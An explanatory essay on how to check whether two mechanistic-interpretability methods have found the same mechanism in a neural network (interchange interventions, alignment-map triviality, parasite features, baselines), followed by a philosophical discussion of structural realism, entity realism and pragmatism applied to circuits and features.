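An interchange intervention tests this correspondence by making the same swap in the algorithm and the network and comparing their outputs. On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, the numbers in each pair are equal and the algorithm outputs 1. On 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair is unequal, so B₁ is 0. Copying this B₁ into the first run changes the algorithm's output to 0. Researchers then copy h₁ and h₂ from the network's run on the second input into its run on the first, and check whether the network also outputs 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of inputs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap.

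The test can show that two methods found the same causal-relational pattern even when they use different components. Suppose one method assigns B₁ to two neurons and another assigns it to a group of SAE features. If both assignments pass the test for the same algorithm, the methods found the same pattern. To show that they also found the same component, researchers would still have to compare the neurons with the span of the features.

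A matched intervention has to make the same change under both descriptions. In the plane example, removing A's 0-degree feature from the point at 20 degrees leaves (0, 0.34), while removing B's 45-degree feature leaves (0.30, −0.30). These ablations will probably have different effects even though both dictionaries are correct. Replacing everything in the plane with its value from another input makes the same change under both. One way to measure any remaining disagreement is

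D = Σ ‖Δ_A(x) − Δ_B(x)‖² / Σ ‖Δ_A(x)‖²

where Δ_A(x) and Δ_B(x) are the changes in the logits on input x. D is 0 if the effects are equal and 1 if B's intervention does nothing.

Rotating the axes within a plane is harmless when a variable corresponds to the whole plane, but may not be when each axis stands for a separate variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out, in general, which changes of representation preserve a given causal abstraction.

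### When the map does the work

Variables often don't correspond to individual neurons, so researchers commonly train an alignment map φ that changes the coordinates. They apply φ to the activations of both runs, swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back to the original coordinates. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses rotations or similar linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if φ can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it. They assume that:

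- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
- every output can be produced from some activation at each layer;
- the network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

If the map between activations and the algorithm's variables is flexible enough, the map itself can supply the algorithm, and the network could have computed the answer in some other way. Roughly, this is because an activation identifies the input that produced it, so the map can compute any variable the algorithm might need. After the swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the required output.

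In one experiment, researchers tested an algorithm for the name-selection task whose single variable records which of two orders the names appear in. With non-linear maps, they reached perfect accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy improved roughly as the model learned the task.

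A flexible map is less successful on new cases. Its accuracy was low when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend making generalisation an important part of such tests. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should consider generalisation and prediction when deciding which maps to allow. The triviality result is a strong objection to accepting a high score from an unrestricted map, but a much weaker objection to accepting a simple map that works on inputs unlike its training inputs.

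Even a linear alignment map can make a feature the model doesn't use appear to control its output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that correctly makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. An alignment map can still make gender appear to control whether the verb is "is" or "are" by using a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for number.

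Suppose the added neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so their positions are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Replacing the coordinate of "man" along the diagonal with that of "woman" moves the activation by (3, 3), to (0, 2). The number coordinate is now positive, so the model predicts "are". The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in number, although gender doesn't affect number in the model itself.

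The researchers call this a parasite feature. They found real examples in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. In the imagined case, changing only the gender neuron would expose the problem, because the output would stay the same. Researchers should therefore separately test the part of a direction that carries the information and the part that changes the output.

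### Predictions on new inputs

Two accounts are more likely to describe the same mechanism if they make the same surprising predictions and tests on the model confirm them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field's explanations. Researchers should write down what each account implies before running the model.

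Easy inputs do little to distinguish between proposed mechanisms because every reasonable account predicts the right answer. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can help identify particular algorithms. The name-selection account passed such a test with prompts that repeated both names. The filler and "alongside" prompts later distinguished between explanations that had made the same predictions for the original prompts.

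A measure of shared predictions has to allow for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Cohen's κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) measures how much two accounts agree beyond chance, where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the accounts were unrelated. If each account predicts success on a random 95% of inputs, they will agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a κ of only about 0.16.

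The same correction weakens one result from the copying study. In models with at least 160 million parameters, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. Given the circuits' average accuracies, unrelated errors would produce agreement of roughly 77% to 91%. The transfer results still show that the circuits do the same job overall, but this agreement is little evidence that they fail on the same examples.

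### Baselines and independence

A similarity score means little until researchers know what score the same procedure gives when there is no shared mechanism. They can use random directions to measure how often vectors match by chance, and random circuits of the same size to measure how often edges do. In the copying study, random edges raised accuracy by 0.01 to 0.03, while edges selected for a particular band raised it by 0.12 to 0.76.

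Networks with random weights are a harder test because they keep the trained network's architecture and input text. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic interpretation scores could still be high. The comparison also needs a positive control, because a test that never detects a difference will make every pair of mechanisms look the same.

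Researchers also need to know how much one method's results vary between runs. If two runs of the same method have a Jaccard index of 0.39, an index of 0.37 between two methods is about as high as one could expect. If the runs agree almost perfectly, an index of 0.37 suggests a real difference between the methods.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each method wrongly reports a mechanism 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. If a common fault fools both in 10% of cases and their other errors are independent, both will be wrong about 11% of the time. Agreement then rules out far fewer mistakes, even though each method is still wrong only 20% of the time.

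Shared faults can be hard to notice. Researchers matched features between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. The team that built the collection told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same random seed, so the training runs were less independent than they looked. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

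To check whether two methods are independent, researchers can list what the methods share, including prompts, assumptions about linearity, ablation type, random seeds and the people who write the labels. They can also run both methods on networks where the mechanism is known to be absent. If the methods tend to wrongly report it in the same networks, their agreement elsewhere deserves less weight.

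### A short procedure

1. Write down the original claim as separate statements about components, roles and causal relations. Include inputs on which rival accounts would give different predictions.
2. Choose a second method with different likely faults, and have someone who doesn't know the expected answer label its results.
3. Run each method several times with different seeds and prompts to measure how much it disagrees with itself.
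4. Compare directions and edges for components. Use subspace overlap for small groups selected in advance.
5. Make the same change to the model under both descriptions, using more than one type of ablation. Limit any alignment map to a simple family and test it on new cases.
6. Repeat the tests on random weights, random parts of the same size and a network with a known difference.
7. Check the predictions from step 1, then report separately whether the components, the roles and the pattern matched.

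## What retention supports: realism about parts, roles or structure

When two descriptions of a network pass these tests, researchers still have to decide what to believe. They might conclude that the parts are real, that only the relations between them are real, or that both descriptions are just convenient. Philosophers of science have long argued about the same choice in physics, where some claims outlive the theories that introduced them. The classic arguments come from Larry Laudan, John Worrall, M. H. A. Newman, Ian Hacking and William Wimsatt. None of them was writing about trained neural networks, so the applications below to curve detectors, attention heads and features are extrapolations.

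### Successful theories that turned out to be wrong

Scientific realists believe that our best theories are roughly true, even about things nobody can observe. Their best-known argument, from Hilary Putnam, is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied that a theory can fail even when the things it describes exist. Atoms exist, but the chemical atomic theory of the eighteenth century worked so badly that most chemists abandoned it. He also argued that a theory can succeed while describing something that doesn't exist, such as the electrical fluid once used to explain why oppositely charged bodies attract.

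Examples of the second kind support the pessimistic induction. Many successful past theories described things that don't exist according to current science. We should expect later scientists to reject some of the central entities of current theories too, because these theories are no different in kind.

A small example from interpretability is the 2022 account of name selection in GPT-2 small, which made a correct prediction about prompts that repeat both names but included a wrong guess that one signal encoded a distance. A realist can answer that the prediction required only that the model rely on detecting repeated names, so the guess about distance contributed nothing to it. Philip Kitcher answered the historical cases similarly, arguing that a theory's success does not justify the parts that did not contribute to it. Someone who followed this rule in 2022 would have been right not to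 accept the guess about distance. But one case can't show that the rule is reliable, and in a less well-studied circuit it may be hard to tell which parts contributed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender object that general arguments for and against realism depend on base rates that nobody knows. They recommend arguing about one theory at a time. The same advice suits interpretability, because nobody has counted how many published mechanisms fail, so the case for a circuit has to rest on the evidence for that circuit.

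### Equations that outlived the ether

In 1989, Worrall proposed a way to accept both the no-miracles argument and the evidence of past failures. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's theory of light, from the early nineteenth century. Fresnel worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. For one of the two directions of polarisation, and ignoring a sign, his equation is

reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

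where i and r are the angles of the incoming and refracted rays, measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. For light that strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the ratio is 0.30. Energy depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of it.

Fresnel thought the amplitude measured vibrations in the ether, an elastic solid that filled all of space. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, it measures the strength of an electromagnetic field, and no solid is involved. The equation stayed the same. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. His position, called structural realism, is that we should believe the structural claims of successful theories but not their claims about the nature of things.

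Researchers changed their minds about what the amplitude in Fresnel's equations is, but kept the equations. The closest parallel in interpretability is probably the formula for the name-selection circuit, which predicts the logit difference from a name signal and a position signal, S_pos. Wang and colleagues took S_pos to be mainly a distance, and Kissane and colleagues later tied it to the word "and". S_pos has the same value on the original prompts under either interpretation, so the formula and its coefficients are unaffected.

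This kind of survival can be easy to achieve, because the formula summarises measurements that any later account has to agree with. Stemeroff (2022) argues that structural realists have to show that the structure is at least partly responsible for a theory's success and represents the same thing before and after the change. Otherwise their position collapses into instrumentalism, which treats theories only as tools for prediction.

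The name-selection circuit meets the second requirement better than one might expect. Both teams studied a signal that passes through the same four heads, and anyone can record those heads' outputs again. The components therefore fix what S_pos refers to, even as its interpretation changes. Fresnel and Maxwell had no comparable way to point to what their amplitudes measured. So the best example of structural survival in interpretability depends on the survival of some parts, which makes it an awkward example for realism about structure alone.

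### Whether structure is all we know or all there is

Structural realism has two main versions. Epistemic structural realists think that the world contains objects with natures of their own, but that we can learn from science only how those objects are related. Ontic structural realists think that the world's structure is at least as basic as its objects. The most radical say that there are no individual objects. Critics such as Anjan Chakravartty reply that relations need things to relate. One answer is that the related things turn out to be structures too.

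The epistemic version is hard to apply to a neural network because the network has no nature hidden from researchers. A neuron's weights, constant and nonlinear function fully specify it, and researchers can read all of them.

The ontic version fits better, at least for the residual stream. Several physicists and philosophers, including Max Born and Hermann Weyl, held that objective properties are those that stay the same when we change how we represent things. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match is such a change. It alters a feature's coordinates but not its relations to other features. For example, if one feature writes along (1, 0) and a later one reads along (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6. A quarter turn changes the directions to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the dot product is still 0.6. The strength of the connection is therefore a fact about the network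 that doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. If two neurons have the values 1 and −1, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair a quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Mixing neurons therefore usually changes what the network computes, although renumbering them does not. This makes the case for treating neurons as individual objects stronger than the case for treating directions in the residual stream that way. Not every neuron is a useful unit, as the polysemantic ones show, but the difference is a reason not to extend the structuralist view of the residual stream to the whole network.

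### Parts that researchers can use

Hacking defended realism about entities rather than theories. In his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, he described physicists who sprayed electrons or positrons onto a small metal ball to change its electric charge while searching for quarks. In his view, the best reason to believe in electrons is that physicists can use them as tools to investigate something else. Theories about electrons can change a great deal without undermining that reason.

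Interpretability suits this argument unusually well because researchers can set any internal quantity to any value. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup-table feature for adding 6 and 9 with a similar one, the year the model predicted in a journal citation changed as the new feature's label implied. If researchers can use a feature this way in unfamiliar text, it is reasonable to regard it as a real part of the model.

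But the ease of intervention also weakens the argument. Interpretability researchers can add any vector to an activation, and many vectors will have some effect, whereas physicists can't spray things that don't exist. Parasite features, which only appear to control a model's output, show that even a reliable, well-labelled effect can mislead. Entity realism about features therefore needs a stricter test than Hacking's slogan suggests. The effect should follow from the label, occur in new settings and depend on the information the feature is supposed to carry.

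The argument also supports different units in different cases. Researchers established much of the name-selection circuit by intervening on whole heads, and they established where Llama 3.1 8B performs addition by intervening on 28 neurons. If being usable makes a part real, then heads, neurons and features can all be real, even though they overlap.

### Things that several methods can detect

In 1981, Wimsatt proposed robustness as a criterion for what is real. On his view, we should regard something as real if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways, because they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. He also warned that robustness can be illusory when the methods share an assumption.

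Previous-token attention has some of the best support across methods. Researchers found it in the attention patterns of individual heads, in interactions between features in Haiku, and in the weights of a small language model, where parameter decomposition attributed it to several heads. All three approaches support the claim that early attention layers pass information forward from recent tokens, but not all of them support the claim that a single head does this.

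Robustness supports only the description that the methods have in common, and the more the methods differ, the vaguer that description tends to be. If one method attributes a job to a head and another attributes it to a direction shared by five heads, the two results together support only the claim that something in the layer does the job. Robustness across different methods therefore supports realism about roles more often than realism about components. This is partly because of how the methods work, since an SAE on a whole layer's output cannot identify a head as its unit.

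Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small are an exception. SAE features, which aren't restricted to single heads, revealed a difference between them, and attention scores, which don't depend on features, confirmed it. Both heads are good candidates for real parts, even if they also have other functions.

### The objection that structure is trivial

Frigg and Votsis (2011) single out Newman's objection to epistemic structural realism as the most notable. Newman (1928) raised it in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman defined two systems as having the same structure if we can pair up their members so that a relation holds in one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds in the other. His example was a group of people and a drawing in which dots stand for the people and lines join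 those who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

But a relation, in the logician's sense, can be any set of pairs. We can define a relation on three teaspoons, a, b and c, that holds only from a to b and from b to c. The teaspoons then form a chain. Any three objects form a chain under some relation, so saying that three things have a chain structure tells us only that there are three of them. Newman concluded that if we knew only the structure of the world, we would know only how many things it contains, apart from what follows by logic.

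Philosophers later restated the problem using a device from Frank Ramsey. Write a theory as Π(O, T), where O stands for its observational terms and T for its theoretical ones. The structural part of the theory is then

∃t Π(O, t)

which means that there are some things, whatever they are, that stand in the right relations to each other and to what we observe. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out that if the theory is consistent and its observational consequences are true, this sentence is true as well, provided there are enough objects. For a language model, the corresponding statement would be that some internal states, related in some way, lead from the prompts to the outputs. That would be true of nearly any model with the right outputs, including one that worked in a completely different way.

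Newman argued that counting only causal relations doesn't answer his objection. That restriction would exclude the teaspoons, which form a chain on paper even though moving one does nothing to the others. Russell already had a notion of causal continuity, but Newman argued that the name adds nothing if we define it only by its structure. For it to add something, we would have to know more about causal continuity than its structure, and then structure wouldn't be all we know.

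For neural networks, the reply works well because researchers know what causal dependence is, apart from the pattern it forms. They test for it by changing one quantity and measuring another. Three parts form six ordered pairs, and a relation can either hold or not hold for each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations between the parts. Saying that some relation forms the chain from a to b to c rules out none of these, but saying that the causal relation forms it rules out 63.

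However, most of those 63 were never possible. If the three parts lie in successive layers, no later part can influence an earlier one in the same pass. Only three arrows remain, a to b, b to c and a to c, which allow eight patterns. The architecture rules out the other 56. A claim that processing happens in stages is therefore weak evidence of agreement between two methods, because the network's designers put the stages in order. The informative parts of the claim are that a affects b, that b affects c, and that a affects c only through b.

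The reply also depends on what may count as a part. If researchers can define parts however they like, they can often find some that have the required causal relations. The triviality result for causal abstraction is a recent argument of this kind, and it resembles Newman's objection. A substantial claim about causal structure must therefore restrict the parts as well as the relations. Realists about causal patterns thus need some view about components, even if only that a simple rule must pick them out.

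Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman's objection fails to show that structural claims are uninformative. Ontic structural realists such as James Ladyman say that the objection doesn't affect them, because they never treated relations as mere sets of pairs. They care about modal structure, which includes what must happen and what would happen if things were different. Interventions on networks test claims about what would happen if things were different, so this version of structuralism seems closest to what interpretability researchers study. Whether it still counts as purely structural matters less to them.

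### Are functional roles structure or content?

A functional role consists of relations between a part, the inputs that activate it and the outputs it affects, and in this it resembles structure. But researchers describe those inputs by their content. A curve detector responds to curves, and without the word "curves", all that remains of the role is that something responds to something. In the terms of Williams and colleagues, the role connects an internal vehicle with the content it represents.

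The name-selection circuit shows why the classification matters. The diagrams from 2022 and 2024 have the same arrows, but the 2024 diagram relabels a signal about distance as a signal about "and". A structural realist who looks only at the arrows will say that the account survived, while a realist about content will say that part of it was wrong.

Researchers could turn the labels into more structure. The filler and "alongside" tests, used to decide between distance and "and", measured relations between inputs and outputs, and researchers could add those relations to the diagram. The two diagrams would then differ, and the structural realist would have to admit that some structure was lost. Stathis Psillos makes a similar point against structural realism in general. He argues that the nature and structure of a physical entity form a continuum, because describing what something is like largely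 means describing the laws it obeys.

If Psillos is right, it is more useful to ask how detailed the surviving description is than to ask whether structure or content survived. In the name-selection circuit, the coarse pattern survived but the finer one changed. Curve detectors do not fit the usual structuralist view, because the content of the account survived while much of the structure remains untested.

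In Othello-GPT, both changed but remain connected. The equation c = t · m, where t records whose turn it is, translates between the description of the board in terms of black and white (c) and the one in terms of "mine" and "yours" (m). When black is to move, t is 1 and the two descriptions coincide. Physicists similarly expect a new theory to reproduce an old one in a limited domain, as relativity reproduces Newton's mechanics at low speeds. The later description, in terms of "mine" and "yours", also explains why the earlier one needed non-linear probes, which the survival of a pattern alone would not do.

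### Units chosen for a purpose

A pragmatist would say it is a mistake to ask which units are real. Williams and colleagues compare networks to living things, which biologists study at levels ranging from ecosystems to molecules. Something treated as a single activity at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. No level is uniquely mechanistic, and researchers choose between them according to their aims. Williams and colleagues suggest that controlling outputs, understanding generalisation and detecting deception may call for different decompositions.

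Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes a similar view of where explanations should stop. He uses the curve detectors to illustrate how researchers divide a system into parts, assign activities to the parts and trace how they are organised. He treats artificial neurons as abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware, so an explanation could in principle continue down to that level. Where it stops depends on practical considerations and on the interests of the people who want the explanation.

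Some decompositions are still better than others, because once researchers have chosen a purpose, the network determines how well each decomposition serves it. Someone who wants to edit the weights can find that a feature-based description works badly. Perspectival realism, which Michela Massimi defends, is a more realist position. It holds that science describes what is possible and necessary in the world, but that these descriptions depend on a point of view.

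Pragmatists have more trouble explaining why methods agree when nobody designed them to. The training objective of Gorton's SAE included nothing specific to curves, yet some of its features responded very much like known curve neurons. If units were only a matter of convenience, the similarity would be a coincidence. A pragmatist can reply that sparse features and single neurons both suit researchers who prefer simple parts, but that preference does not explain why both methods find curves at similar orientations in the same layer.

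Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern may reconcile the two sides. Roughly, a pattern is real if it gives a simpler description of something and supports predictions about it. In this sense a wave is real for a surfer, even though it consists entirely of water. Similarly, a complete table of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, but a table of 100 entries is enough to give the final digit of every sum. If an account of a model in terms of final digits predicts its errors and its responses to interventions, the digits are a real pattern in the model, even though the model consists entirely of weights. The same weights can contain several real patterns, and a researcher's purpose can determine which one to use, but it doesn't create the pattern.

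### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

Laudan's argument concerns things nobody could inspect. Nineteenth-century physicists had no complete list of what light was made of, so later physicists could conclude that the ether didn't exist. Interpretability researchers have every weight from the start, so no future method will show that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small doesn't exist, although one may show that it is a poor unit of explanation. The pessimistic induction therefore threatens claims about what the parts do and how they should be grouped, but not claims that they exist. Because the remaining disagreements persist even with all the numbers available, they are more about description than about hidden facts.

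Changes of method also differ from changes of theory. Maxwell's theory contradicts Fresnel's about what light is, but two dictionaries whose features lie at different angles in the same plane are compatible, just as a distance in miles is compatible with the same distance in kilometres. So if a new method finds different units, the old ones need not have been mistakes. Glick (2019), in *Pluralist Structural Realism*, argues that the structuralist reply to theory change can also be applied to descriptions that scientists use at the same time. On this view, someone can accept several models of one system and still be a realist about the structure the models share. This view suits interpretability better than Worrall's original argument, though some disagreements in the field, such as the one about the position signal, are real contradictions.

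The structure that survives in interpretability also differs in kind from Fresnel's equations, which predict exact quantities for any angle and any pair of transparent materials. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability is still largely qualitative and depends more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. Many of its most exact equations, such as the one for attention scores, survive a change of method because they are part of the model's design and did not have to be discovered. The name-selection formula is a discovery, but it covers one task in one model. Barry Gower has argued that structural realism is less plausible outside physics. Others are more hopeful about biology, provided that "structure" means how a system is organised instead of the laws it obeys. Circuits resemble organisation in this sense,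 so they may have more in common with the biological cases.

Finally, the interpretability results have survived for only a short time. About four decades separate Fresnel's work on reflection from Maxwell's theory, and Laudan drew his examples from several centuries, but most of these results date from 2020 or later. The methods used to re-examine them often share assumptions and sometimes authors. Realists usually answer Laudan by restricting their claims to mature theories that have made successful new predictions. Interpretability has made some such predictions but is hardly mature, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers often describe it as "pre-paradigmatic". By the realists' own standard, its surviving results cannot yet count for much in the general debate about science, although they can still support particular claims about particular networks.

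### What writers on interpretability say

Philosophers and researchers who write about interpretability disagree about realism, although few of them put it in those terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are close to traditional realism. They hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They also call interpretability explanations "ontic", philosophers' term for explanations that refer to real things and processes instead of only helping someone understand. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single true decomposition but agree that explanations should identify causes. The two views are compatible if a network contains many explanations and none is privileged.

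Researchers' use of the word "feature" shows the same uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues list four meanings: a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary and a node in a circuit. They think this ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, looked for structuralist assumptions in papers on learned representations. Culcu narrowed 27 search results to five papers and classified them by whether they treat individual components as real, whether they regard structure as discovered or imposed, and whether they regard discovered structure as empirical or mathematical. Three papers fit structural idealism, the view that people impose structures for their own purposes. One was eliminative, treating components as mere nodes, and one was non-eliminative. None fit structural realism, and Culcu concludes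 that machine learning has overwhelmingly adopted a pragmatic outlook.

Five papers can't support such a broad conclusion. Even in a random sample, finding no structural realists among five would be compatible with a true share of up to about 45%, by the usual 95% standard. Culcu acknowledges that the sample was not random, because papers had to be understandable to a single researcher, who also did all the classification. The five include general discussions of interpretability, such as Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and work on reasoning with ontologies and on explainable reinforcement learning, but no studies of circuits or SAEs. Culcu treats words such as "uncover" and "reveal" as signs that an author regards structure as discovered. Circuit researchers often write this way, so a review of their papers might well produce a different result.

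Culcu's framework also combines two questions that can have different answers. One is whether a network's representations capture structure in the world, such as the real causes of the images it sees. The other is whether a researcher's description captures structure in the network. Othello-GPT could represent the board with shortcuts that only approximate the rules of the game, and a circuit diagram could still describe those shortcuts correctly. A researcher can therefore be a realist about the circuits in a model without believing that the model captures the structure of anything outside it.
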